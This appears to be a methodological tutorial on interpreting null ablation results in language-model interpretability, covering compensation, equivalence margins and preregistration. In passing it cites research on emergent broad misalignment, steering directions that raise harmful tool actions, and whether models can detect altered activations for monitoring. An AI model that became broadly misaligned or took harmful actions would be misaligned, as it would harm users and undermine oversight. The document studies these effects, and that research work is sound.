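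Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points. In the invented study, the researcher could make a similar comparison by removing a direction linked to an unrelated behaviour, such as writing formally, and measuring how often the model gives up.

### A persona removal and its costs

Even a very large effect can be hard to separate from damage. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace during training, broad misalignment fell from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing a random subspace left it at 27.5 percent. Both subspaces had the same number of dimensions and were removed at the same layers, but the two removals may have taken away different shares of the activations' squared length. On average, a random four-dimensional subspace contains less than 0.1 percent of the squared length of a 5,120-dimensional activation. Nadaf did not run a control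 matched on this share.

After the removal, the model's score on the narrow task it was trained on fell from 0.902 to zero, although Nadaf had required the score to stay within 5 points. This fall is not independent evidence of damage, because the score comes from the same alignment ratings as the main outcome. The narrow task was to give bad advice, so anything that makes the model's replies better aligned will lower the score.

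Coherence ratings rose from 85.9 to 96.3, so garbled text is unlikely to explain the drop in misalignment. But Nadaf did not test the model's general abilities or its ability to portray bad characters after this removal. It is therefore unclear whether the model lost only its tendency towards misalignment or also its ability to represent such characters.

Another experiment in the study has a more informative control. Nadaf prevented training from changing the weights along a set of directions linked to misalignment, and a score for portraying a capable bad character on request fell from 9.31 to 3.50. When Nadaf protected a random set of directions instead, the score was 9.56. The drop therefore came from constraining those particular directions, not from constraining the weights in general.

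Nadaf reports a perplexity of 17.3 on held-out text for a separate edit, made to the weights after training, but gives no matching figure for the unedited model. If the original perplexity was 17.0, the edit raised the loss by only 0.02. If it was 12.0, the loss rose by 0.37, which would be serious damage. Nadaf therefore uses the figure only to rule out gross damage.

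## What a valid null result leaves open: redundancy and compensation

Suppose the invented study has passed every check: the interval lies inside the 3-point margin, the removal took place, the positive control worked and the damage is small. The researcher can conclude that removing the direction changes the rate of giving up by less than 3 points. The intact model may still use the direction, because another component may carry the same signal or start to carry it once the direction is gone.

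### Two heads that can each do the job

Imagine that two attention heads, A and B, both respond to the user's objection, and that the model's reply depends on a score:

s = a + b + 0.5

Here a and b are the outputs of the two heads. The model keeps its answer if s is positive and gives it up if s is negative. Each head outputs +2 for a prompt with no objection and −1 for a prompt with a persuasive one. The table gives the results for a prompt with a persuasive objection.

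| Intervention | a | b | Score | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −1.5 | Gives up |
| Remove head A | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | Gives up |
| Remove head B | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | Gives up |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | Keeps the answer |
| Copy in head A's output from a prompt with no objection | +2 | −1 | +1.5 | Keeps the answer |

Removing either head alone changes no replies, so a study of head A would find an effect of exactly zero, however many prompts it used. But removing both heads makes the model keep its answer every time.

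The score is a finer measure and would show that the model uses head A, because removing head A raises the score by 1. But if head B were a backup that output 0 while head A was present and −1 once head A was removed, even the score would stay the same.

The last row shows that activation patching can give the opposite impression from ablation. Copying in head A's output from the other prompt moves the score by 3, the difference between the head's outputs on the two prompts. Removing the head moves the score by only 1, the size of its output on this prompt. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that neither quantity limits the other. Every single-component patch can therefore change a decision that no single-component ablation changes, even if no component changes its output when another is removed.

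### How researchers discovered compensation

In real models, other components do react when one is edited. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found an early example in GPT-2 small, described in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied the task that Li and Janson later used. The model reads that Mary and John went somewhere and that John gave something away, and it should name Mary as the recipient. They measured the difference between the two names' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.

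Three heads copied the correct name to the output. When Wang and colleagues removed all three, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because other heads took over. The team called the eight most influential of these backup heads. They suspected that dropout caused this, since it randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favors networks that still work without them.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. They compared two measures of a layer's importance on 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds directly to the logit of the model's preferred token. The total effect is how much that logit changes when researchers remove the layer and later layers respond.

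When a layer in the middle of the model was ablated, later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost logit, so the ablation would show less than a third of the layer's direct contribution. Some of the recovery came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before. The rest came from late MLP blocks that normally lower the preferred token's logit and now lowered it less. Similarly, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 percent of the recovery in the Mary and John task to two heads that normally lower the copied name's logit.

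Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then removed single heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3. Researchers have found self-repair in several families of models. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next, sometimes exceeding the head's original contribution.

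Some of this recovery occurs because the model rescales its final activation to a standard size before computing its logits. Removing a head usually makes that activation smaller, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that this accounts for up to 30 percent of self-repair, so a researcher who sees compensation has not necessarily found a backup component. How often the enlargement occurs can depend on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the enlargement occurred every time with zero ablation and 91 percent of the time with resampled values.

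### Recent measurements

Compensation may be weaker in larger models. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) compared six Pythia models, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on the Mary and John task. The researchers removed heads that copy the correct name, and compared the models at the point where the removed heads' direct contributions totalled 0.5 logits. The smallest model compensated fully and ended 0.05 logits above its original logit difference, while the largest ended about 0.38 below. On this task, a null result from a small model is therefore weaker evidence that a component is unused than one from a large model.

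Later layers also partly cancel earlier ones in unedited models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found this in five of seven families of open-weight models, including Llama 3 and Qwen2. The contributions of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, where 0 means right angles and −1 means opposite directions. If two contributions are equally long, a value of −0.2 means the second cancels a fifth of the first.

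The next layer also adjusted its correction to the strength of the previous layer's output. Removing a layer's contribution can therefore remove the correction too, which makes the net effect smaller even without backup. Patrawala and colleagues did not find this pattern in GPT-2, where Wang and colleagues had found backup heads, so the two forms of compensation need not occur together.

### Removing several components together

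The most direct test for redundancy is to remove the suspected components together. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues gave vision-language models a picture of, for example, a blue strawberry and asked what colour strawberries usually are. Removing a small group of heads changed the answer from the usual colour to the pictured one in 68 to 96 percent of cases. In Qwen-VL 7B, 85.5 percent of the examples that changed kept the usual colour when the team removed only one head from the group, whichever head it was. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3 percent.

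A joint ablation needs the single ablations for comparison. If removing A and B together lowers the rate of giving up by 9 points, the two may be redundant, or B may be responsible for the whole effect. With E for each estimated effect, the interaction is:

I = E_AB − E_A − E_B

If removing A alone changes the rate by −0.5 points, removing B alone changes it by −1, and removing both changes it by −9, the interaction is −9 + 0.5 + 1, or −7.5 points. This is strong evidence of redundancy if its confidence interval is well away from zero. If removing B alone had changed the rate by −8.5 points, the interaction would be zero.

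Researchers also have to decide which components to remove together. The 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit alone form 325 pairs and about 67 million possible sets. Researchers can narrow the search by removing the first component and then looking in the edited model for whatever has replaced it, which is how Wang and colleagues found the backup heads. In the invented study, the researcher could record activations after removing the direction, fit a new direction to them, and remove both. They should choose both directions using pilot prompts and test their removal on new ones.

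Testing only some sets of components can miss a large effect. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the full model and from their circuit running alone, then compared the logit differences. A large gap would mean that the circuit was missing something. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads produced only small gaps. But when they built sets one head at a time to maximize the gap, it reached 87 percent of the original logit difference. A joint ablation that passes an equivalence test therefore rules out redundancy only among the components removed.

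Larger edits also do more damage, and the damage can appear suddenly. In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025), perplexity stayed stable as the researchers removed more neurons, then rose sharply past a threshold. Researchers should therefore test for damage with the exact joint edit they use. Lietzow and colleagues did this by asking what colour the object in the picture was. Removing the same heads changed at most 7.5 percent of the answers, so general damage is unlikely to explain their main result.

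### Removing a direction at every layer

The invented study removes its direction at every layer so that later layers cannot write it back. But those layers may still receive the same information along another direction.

Jalal-Kamali took the same precaution in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, but some clarifying questions remained after the removal, possibly because the fitted direction was imprecise. Jalal-Kamali fitted the direction separately on two halves of the prompts, and the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.82. Removing one version would leave about 57 percent of the other's length, since √(1 − 0.82²) is 0.57. A researcher could remove both versions together to see whether more of the behaviour disappears.

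A null result is stronger evidence if the direction was removed at every layer. But this removal also disturbs everything else that the model represents along that direction, so an effect is harder to attribute to the behaviour under study.

### Measuring a contribution before the model compensates

Researchers can also stop later components from responding. After removing the name-copying heads, Gupta and colleagues fixed selected later heads at their outputs from the unedited model. They first fixed only the backup heads, then also the suppressing heads, which normally lower the correct name's logit. The table gives the loss in the logit difference, where a negative loss is a gain.

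| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Loss when the model can respond freely | −0.07 | 0.58 |
| Loss with backup heads held fixed | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Loss with backup and suppressing heads held fixed | 0.73 | 1.02 |

An ordinary ablation of the smaller model would suggest that these heads contribute nothing. Holding the other heads fixed reveals a contribution of 0.73 logits. The ordinary ablation misses nearly all of it because the suppressing heads suppress less once these heads are removed, which offsets the loss.

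This method can itself cause losses because it creates combinations of activations that the model would never produce. In the larger model, the final loss exceeded the direct contribution the team had removed. Rushing and Nanda suggest milder precautions, such as avoiding zero ablation or holding only the final rescaling fixed.

A researcher can also calculate a component's direct contribution without editing or damaging the model, by measuring how far the component's output points towards one answer's logit and away from the other's. This misses components that work through others. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect, so a model may still use a component whose direct contribution is small.

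### Checking whether the signal has returned

A null result after a removal means little if the model still has the signal. Jiang tested for this by training new probes on the edited activations. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf used a different test after editing the original model's weights. The edit, made before any training on bad advice, removed the persona subspace from six weight matrices at three layers, so those matrices could no longer write along it.

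Nadaf then added the persona direction to the activations at increasing doses and measured the log-probability of misaligned replies relative to aligned ones on 75 prompts. If the edit had removed the model's tendency towards misalignment, a larger dose should have been needed to restore it. But 0.15 was the smallest tested dose that raised the measure by more than 4 in both the edited and the unedited model. The edited model also responded 1.21 times as steeply to the dose, with an interval from 1.12 to 1.37. Adding a random direction never raised the measure by more than 4.

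Nadaf also extracted the persona direction again from the edited model. About 97 percent of its squared length lay inside the subspace that the edit was supposed to clear. The model has 48 layers with two matrices of this type in each, and 90 of the 96 could still write to that subspace, so the finding does not mean that the weights had grown back, as Nadaf points out. If behaviour had not changed after this edit, a researcher would have learned little about whether the model uses the direction, because the direction was still there.

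The dose test is weaker evidence than the new extraction. The added direction went straight into the activations, bypassing the edited matrices, and the edit did not change how later layers process it, so an unchanged threshold is unsurprising. The doses were also 0.075 apart, so the test could have missed a smaller shift. Nadaf measured only the probabilities of fixed replies and did not generate new ones.

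Removing each new direction the researcher finds can damage the model, because the check becomes a progressively larger joint ablation. Training a probe or extracting a direction is safe because neither changes the model.

### Four claims that a null result might support

Researchers use null results to support four different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that can support it | What may still be true |
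|---|---|---|
| Not necessary: the behaviour persists without the component | An equivalence test after removing the component | Several components can each produce the behaviour |
| Not sufficient: supplying the component's signal does not produce the behaviour | An equivalence test after adding the signal where the behaviour is normally absent | The component matters in combination with others |
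| Not used: the component plays no part in the unedited model's behaviour | Null results from single and joint removals, and with later components held fixed | The model uses it alongside a backup that nobody tested |
| Not represented: the activations do not contain the information | Probes that perform no better than chance, although they can detect a similar signal planted in the activations | The information is in a form that these probes cannot read |

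A component can be sufficient even when it is unnecessary. In the toy case, for example, head A was unnecessary, but copying in its output was enough to change the reply. Because a component can also be necessary without being sufficient, a null result from steering cannot support a claim that the component is unnecessary.

Whether a component is necessary can also depend on when the researcher removes it. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace throughout training on bad advice, no broad misalignment developed. Removing it only while the trained model generated replies eliminated 36 percent of the misalignment (interval 17 to 52 percent). The trained model may have had other ways to produce the behaviour, or the later removal may have been less effective.

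Information can also be present in a model without affecting the behaviour. Jalal-Kamali trained a probe on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to predict whether the model would ask a clarifying question. The probe was right 87 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A probe on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters predicted the larger model's behaviour correctly 72 percent of the time. This is probably because some prompts are more ambiguous than others and both models represent that ambiguity. Even a perfect null result from an ablation therefore cannot show that a model does not represent something.

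## How to fix the decision rule in advance: a complete plan

The researcher in the invented study has to choose a margin, an outcome, a unit of analysis, a dose, rules for excluding data and a set of controls. Any of these choices can change the verdict. A researcher who makes them after seeing the results can, without noticing, favour the options that give the verdict they hoped for. To prevent this, researchers preregister the study by writing down their choices and the rule for reaching a verdict, then depositing a dated copy before running the main study.

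### A margin chosen after the results

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of a decade of statistical reform, recommends that researchers choose and justify the smallest effect of interest before they see the data. If they set the margin afterward, they can always make it wide enough to declare equivalence, however large the true effect is. Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, give the extreme case of a researcher who sees a 90 percent interval from −0.2 to 0.5 and then sets the margin at 0.51. In simulations where researchers fitted the margin to the data only some of the time, the error rate rose with the correlation between the margin and the data.

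Modest adjustments to the margin also do harm. Suppose the true effect of removing the direction is to lower the rate of giving up by 3.5 points, and the study has 900 prompts and a standard error of 1 point. A researcher who fixed the margin at 3 points would call this effect negligible about 2 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for a researcher who started at 3 points but would widen the margin to as much as 5 if the effect didn't pass at 3.

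Narrowing a margin after seeing the results is less dangerous than widening it. Campbell and Gustafson quote European drug regulators on a trial with limits of 80 and 125 percent. If the interval runs from 90 to 115 percent, the regulators accept that narrower range as a conclusion. If it runs from 75 to 120 percent, they do not let the company widen the limits. But a researcher who always claims the narrowest margin that passes will often fail to repeat the result. An identical second study would pass at that margin only if its estimate were closer to zero than the first study's, which happens half the time.

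Campbell and Gustafson argue that the margin must be independent of the data, no matter when someone writes it down. In one diabetes trial, the company had set no margin for showing that its inhaled insulin was not inferior to another treatment. The FDA still accepted the claim because its standard margin for insulins was 0.4 percentage points and the interval reached only 0.3.

A margin set in advance can still be bad. In two trials, the anticlotting drug ximelagatran met a preset margin of 2 percentage points in the rate of strokes and other clots, but FDA advisers later judged that margin too generous. They also worried about liver damage, and the FDA refused approval.

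Campbell and Gustafson suggest asking an independent party to set the margin, since researchers want publishable results. For an ablation study, this could be a colleague who knows the research question but has not seen any results.

### Why an exclusion bound is still worth reporting

A researcher who set no margin can still report the exclusion bound. For an interval centred on the estimate, the bound is:

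B = |E| + 1.645 SE

The true effect is smaller in magnitude than B at least 95 percent of the time. Suppose the true effect θ is positive. B is never less than E + 1.645 SE, so θ can reach B only if the estimate falls at least 1.645 standard errors below θ, which happens 5 percent of the time. The same argument works for a negative effect.

Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, argue that researchers should report this kind of bound instead of testing a fixed margin, because readers can apply the bound to their own decisions. With a bound of 2.5 points, the developer whose users dispute 100,000 correct answers a month, at a cost of $1 for each one the model gives up, can be 95 percent confident that the edit will add at most $2,500 a month. Passing a test with a 3-point margin would only limit the added cost to $3,000. Koobs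 and Koning accept that a fixed margin is appropriate when a decision depends only on which side of the margin the effect falls.

Campbell and Gustafson also allow researchers without a preset margin to report the interval, but consider this less formal than an equivalence test. Koobs and Koning reply that their guarantee is just as formal. The disagreement is easier to settle if we separate the claim that an effect is below a certain size from the claim that it is negligible. In the original version of the invented study, the interval ran from −3.6 to +1.6. This supports the claim that any effect is smaller than 3.6 points, with the usual 95 percent guarantee, but not the claim that any effect is negligible, because nobody has argued that 3.6 points is too small to matter.

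The guarantee also requires choosing the confidence level in advance. It fails if a researcher calculates bounds at many levels and picks the most attractive one. Koobs and Koning address this with e-values, which are measures of evidence that average at most 1 when the hypothesis under test is true. Bounds built from e-values have a weaker guarantee, which holds on average even if the researcher chooses the level after seeing the data. Drug regulators still require a fixed margin.

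### How three studies handled a missing margin

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied what happens when a newer version replaces a language model that scores research proposals. They tested whether giving both versions the same facts would close the gap between their scores. The gap changed by 0.060 standard deviations, and the data excluded changes of 0.143 or more. Zhang and Yang reported such "exclusion bounds" for all their null results, but explicitly declined to declare equivalence because the bounds came from the data.

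Zhang and Yang were less careful with a null result about lists of known defects. An exploratory comparison had suggested that giving both versions these lists narrowed the gap by 0.214 standard deviations. A replication with another family of models gave −0.082, and they say it "killed" the earlier finding. But the replication's 95 percent interval runs from −0.493 to 0.329, which includes 0.214. In their appendix, they correctly call this result inconclusive, with an exclusion bound of 0.427, but they label it null in a table elsewhere.

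In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara chose to report the tightest margin the data supported rather than set one. The study used AUROC, where chance is 50 percent, to measure how well the models' answers separated altered from unaltered runs. Over 11,216 pairs, the models scored about 50.07 percent, and the tightest supported margin was 0.11 percentage points at the 5 percent level.

Ferrara did not choose a margin but still had to explain why 0.11 points is negligible, and argued that a model scoring 50.1 percent would order only one more pair in a thousand correctly than guessing would. No monitoring scheme could use such a weak signal. The missing margin matters little in this study because the bound is tight enough to pass almost any margin a reader might propose. Ferrara also gives a bound of 0.15 points with a p-value below 0.0001, and quotes it in the abstract. Koobs and Koning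 warn against choosing among such bounds and p-values after seeing them, though here every candidate bound is tiny.

Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tested a margin, but only after seeing their results. They looked for directions that make models more or less likely to propose harmful actions with software tools, such as filtering out job candidates from poor neighbourhoods. To find a direction, they needed labels showing which prompts led to harmful actions. They took these labels from either the model itself or a compressed copy, and compared the effects of the two resulting directions. Their planned tests found no significant difference, and they correctly stated that this established neither superiority nor equivalence.

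A reviewer then suggested a margin of 7 percentage points. All five comparisons passed. Bonás and colleagues labeled the analysis exploratory, noting that nobody had shown that a 7-point difference was negligible. They also left out a comparison in which both directions had a strength of zero. Its outputs were identical, so it would have passed at any margin.

The label was appropriate, because a 7-point margin is too wide for one of the models. In Ministral-3-8B, the direction found with the model's own labels raised the rate of harmful actions by only 6.3 points, so a direction with no effect would differ from it by less than the margin. The intervals are more informative than the verdict, since they extend as far as 3.4 and 1.1 points from zero for the two Ministral comparisons and 5.5 points for one Llama comparison. Bonás and colleagues use only the estimates when they conclude that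 the effects "differ by at most 1.8" points.

### The other choices to fix in advance

A researcher who fixes the margin in advance but not the outcome can still wrongly conclude equivalence. Suppose the researcher runs independent tests on five outcomes, and the direction's true effect on each outcome exactly equals the margin for that outcome. Each test has a 5 percent chance of wrongly passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 23 percent.

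An exclusion rule can change an estimate by more than the size of the estimated effect. Many of the models in Ferrara's study sometimes gave answers that the scoring program could not read. Ferrara dropped the pairs containing these answers and estimated detection at 0.0039 on a standardized scale where zero is chance. Counting unreadable answers as no evidence of detection would have changed the estimate to −0.1217. The tight bound therefore applies only to pairs in which both answers were readable.

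Researchers should choose the strength of an edit on separate data. Bonás and colleagues tried six strengths on 17 scenarios separate from the 40 test scenarios. They rejected any strength that lowered accuracy on legitimate tool tasks by more than 5 points, then took the weakest one that worked about as well as the best. Using separate scenarios kept them from choosing a strength because it happened to suit the test scenarios. The test was still not entirely fresh, because they had already inspected outcomes on the same 40 scenarios in earlier work.

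The plan should also set the sample size. Zhang and Yang looked at one comparison after nine proposals and saw an apparently significant difference, which disappeared once they had the planned number. A researcher hoping for a null result could make the opposite mistake by stopping as soon as the interval fits inside the margin.

Cochran, Dodson and Nore (2026), in *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context*, set almost everything in advance except the equivalence margin. They tested whether giving a speech transcription model names and vocabulary in its prompt reduced its errors on old interview tapes. Before scoring the main batch, they registered their hypotheses, exclusions and statistical plan. They also registered a hash of the analysis code, a short string that changes if anyone edits the file. For one transcription model, the 95 percent interval for the change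 in word error rate ran from −1.1 to +1.0 points. They declined to call this equivalence because they had not registered a margin.

Their study also shows why the unit of analysis needs to be chosen in advance. The data came from 19 cassette sides of interviews with only eight people. For a second model, the interval was −2.5 to +7.0 points when Cochran and colleagues treated the sides as independent, and −25.5 to +14.6 when they grouped them by interviewee. A later rerun showed that repeating the same transcription could change the error rate by more than the differences they were studying.

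Plans sometimes turn out to be wrong, and readers can judge a change to a plan only if it is documented. Ferrara had set a rule that the probes that detect altered activations should score no more than 10 points above chance after the labels were shuffled. But the highest shuffled score tends to rise with the number of shuffles, so a more thorough check is more likely to fail. The check failed, and Ferrara reported the failure, explained the flaw in the rule and gave a better comparison, which the real probes passed easily. Zhang and Yang logged 17 amendments to their plan, each written before they saw the results it affected.

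### The plan for the invented study

The researcher now has everything needed to write a plan. Call the language model Model A.

| Choice | What the researcher fixes |
|---|---|
| Model and prompts | One exact version of Model A; 900 new factual questions that it answers correctly, each followed by a mistaken objection |
| Outcome | The change in the percentage of correct answers that the model gives up, scored by a fixed grader |
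| Unit of analysis | The question, with one reply in each condition |
| Dose | Full removal of the direction at every layer and token position |
| Delivery check | After the edit, activations have no component along the direction, apart from rounding error |
| Margin | 3 points either way, half the cautious estimate of a known effect |
| Main test | The 90 percent interval lies inside the margin |
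| Positive control | Partial removal of another direction, scaled on pilot prompts to lower the rate by about 6 points; its 90 percent interval must lie wholly below −3 |
| General damage | Accuracy on 2,000 unrelated questions; the lower limit must be above −2 points |
| Exclusions | None; the researcher counts unreadable replies first as giving up and then as keeping the answer, and the main test must pass both ways |
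| Random control | Twenty random directions of matched size, to help interpret any effect that appears |
| Joint rule | The researcher claims a negligible effect only if the delivery check, main test, positive control and damage test all pass |

The required sample from the earlier calculation was 856 prompts. With 900, the main test has about an 82 percent chance of passing if the true effect is zero. The plan covers only full removal, so the result will not show whether the replacement value matters.

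### The result

With the direction removed, the rate of giving up changes by −0.4 points, with a 90 percent interval from −2.0 to 1.2. The standard error is 1.0, so the test statistics are 2.6 for the lower equivalence limit and −3.4 for the upper one, and the overall p-value is 0.005. The positive control lowers the rate by 5.5 points, with an interval from −7.1 to −3.9, entirely below −3. On unrelated questions, the lower confidence limit for the change in accuracy is −1.42 points, within the allowance of 2. The delivery check passes, and the grader can read every reply.

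The researcher can therefore write: "When we fully remove this direction at every layer of Model A, the rate at which the model gives up a correct answer after a mistaken objection changes by less than 3 percentage points." The estimate and interval should come immediately after this sentence. Knopov and Shvai recommend reporting the interval together with the margin so that readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the margin and the direction of any remaining difference.

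This sentence describes the total effect of the removal, including any damage. With the 2-point damage allowance, a claim about the direct effect alone would require the interval to stay within 2 points of zero. The unrounded interval reaches −2.05, so the researcher cannot make that claim. The positive control tested only for a fall, so the evidence that the study could have detected a rise is less direct.

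### Verdicts when a part fails

A single failed part changes what the researcher can conclude, and the plan should state how. In each row, all parts not mentioned have passed.

| What happens | Example | Verdict | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The interval is too wide | −3.6 to +1.6 | Inconclusive; effects up to 3.6 points remain possible | Plan a new study with more prompts |
| The positive control fails | The control's interval is −5.8 to −2.4 | No conclusion that the effect is negligible, even if the main interval is narrow | Find the fault or choose a better control |
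| Damage exceeds the allowance | The lower limit for accuracy is −2.6 | The total change is small, but damage may be hiding an effect | Use a more selective edit |
| The effect is real but negligible | −2.1 to −0.5 | There is an effect, and it is smaller than 3 points | Report both facts |
| The delivery check fails | Half of the component remains | The study did not test full removal | Correct the code and run the study again |

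A failed positive control rules out only a null conclusion, so a main interval from −7.5 to −3.5 would still show an effect.

The plan with 900 prompts cannot produce the verdict "real but negligible". With a standard error of 1 point, an estimate must be more than 1.96 points from zero to be statistically significant, but less than 1.36 points from zero to pass the equivalence test. An estimate can meet both conditions only if the standard error is below about 0.83 points, which requires roughly 1,300 prompts. Researchers who expect a small real effect should plan for at least that many.

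*The Organization of Inference* (2026) reports a failed equivalence test. The margin was 10 percentage points in success rate on 40 tasks, and two versions of one comparison gave estimates of −10.00 and −9.58 points, with p-values of 0.500 and 0.471. An estimate exactly at the margin always gives a p-value of 0.5. If every effect was equally plausible beforehand, the true effect is then as likely to be beyond the margin as inside it. The 95 percent intervals included a large disadvantage and almost no advantage, so the result looks more like a possible harm than an absence of effect. The margin appears in an internal protocol, but the archived materials contain no cost or power calculation to justify it, so readers cannot tell whether a 9-point loss would have been acceptable.

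### When to correct for multiple tests

The joint rule for the invented study combines three statistical tests: the main test, the positive control and the damage test. Like TOST, it needs no correction for multiple testing, because a false claim requires at least one test to pass by mistake, which happens at most 5 percent of the time.

The cost is lower power. If the main test has an 80 percent chance of passing and the other two have 90 percent each, and the tests are independent, the chance that all three pass is:

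0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.65

If the tests are related, the chance that all of them succeed can be from 60 to 80 percent. For three independent tests to have an 80 percent chance of all succeeding, each would need about a 93 percent chance. The main test would then require around 1,190 prompts.

A correction for multiple tests is necessary when a researcher tests many components and lists the ones that appear not to matter, because each extra test is another chance to make a false claim. Suppose the researcher removes 50 attention heads one at a time, and each has a true effect exactly at the margin. If the tests are independent, the researcher will wrongly list 2.5 heads on average, and there is a 92 percent chance that the list contains at least one mistake.

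The simplest method is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent error rate by the number of tests. Each one-sided test must then pass at the 0.1 percent level, and the number of prompts needed for 80 percent power on each head rises from 856 to about 1,910. Holm's method also keeps the chance of any mistake below 5 percent but is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/50, the next with 0.05/49 and so on, stopping at the first failure. A researcher who can tolerate a few mistakes can instead use the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of wrong entries in the list.

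The same set of tests can need a correction for multiple comparisons for one claim and not for another. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tested all 28 pairs among eight models for equivalence, with a preset margin of 5 points. The stated reason for this margin is the gap of 30 to 48 points between this group and another group of models, and the study also reports results for margins of 3 and 7 points. The claim that all eight models are equivalent requires every pair to pass but needs no correction, while picking out the equivalent pairs would need one. Bonás and colleagues corrected for their five comparisons by using 98 percent intervals, which allows them to state each result separately.

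The correction for multiple testing has to apply to the equivalence tests. Zhang and Yang applied the Benjamini–Hochberg method to 11 tests for a difference and reported that none of their null conclusions changed. The correction could not have changed them, because it can only turn significant differences into non-significant ones. Hardy and Padó's stricter significance threshold had the same weakness.

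### A checklist for reviewers

- Does the abstract state the margin, and does the paper explain why a smaller effect would not matter?
- Can the researchers show, with a dated plan, that they chose the margin before they saw the results? If not, do they report an exclusion bound and avoid the word "equivalent"?
- Did they fix the outcome, sample size, dose and exclusions at the same time, and list any later changes?
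- Would counting the excluded or unreadable replies differently change the verdict?
- Does the standard error treat related prompts, repeated replies or training runs as independent when they are not?
- Does the 90 percent interval, and not only the estimate, lie inside the margin?
- Did the researchers measure the change inside the model, and did the outcome have room to move by more than the margin in both directions?
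- Did a positive control of modest size pass, using the same code, prompts and grader?
- Did they test general damage against an allowance, instead of reporting "no significant drop"?
- If they list several components as unimportant, did they correct the equivalence tests?
- Does the conclusion name the model, dose, outcome and margin, and does the title claim anything broader?
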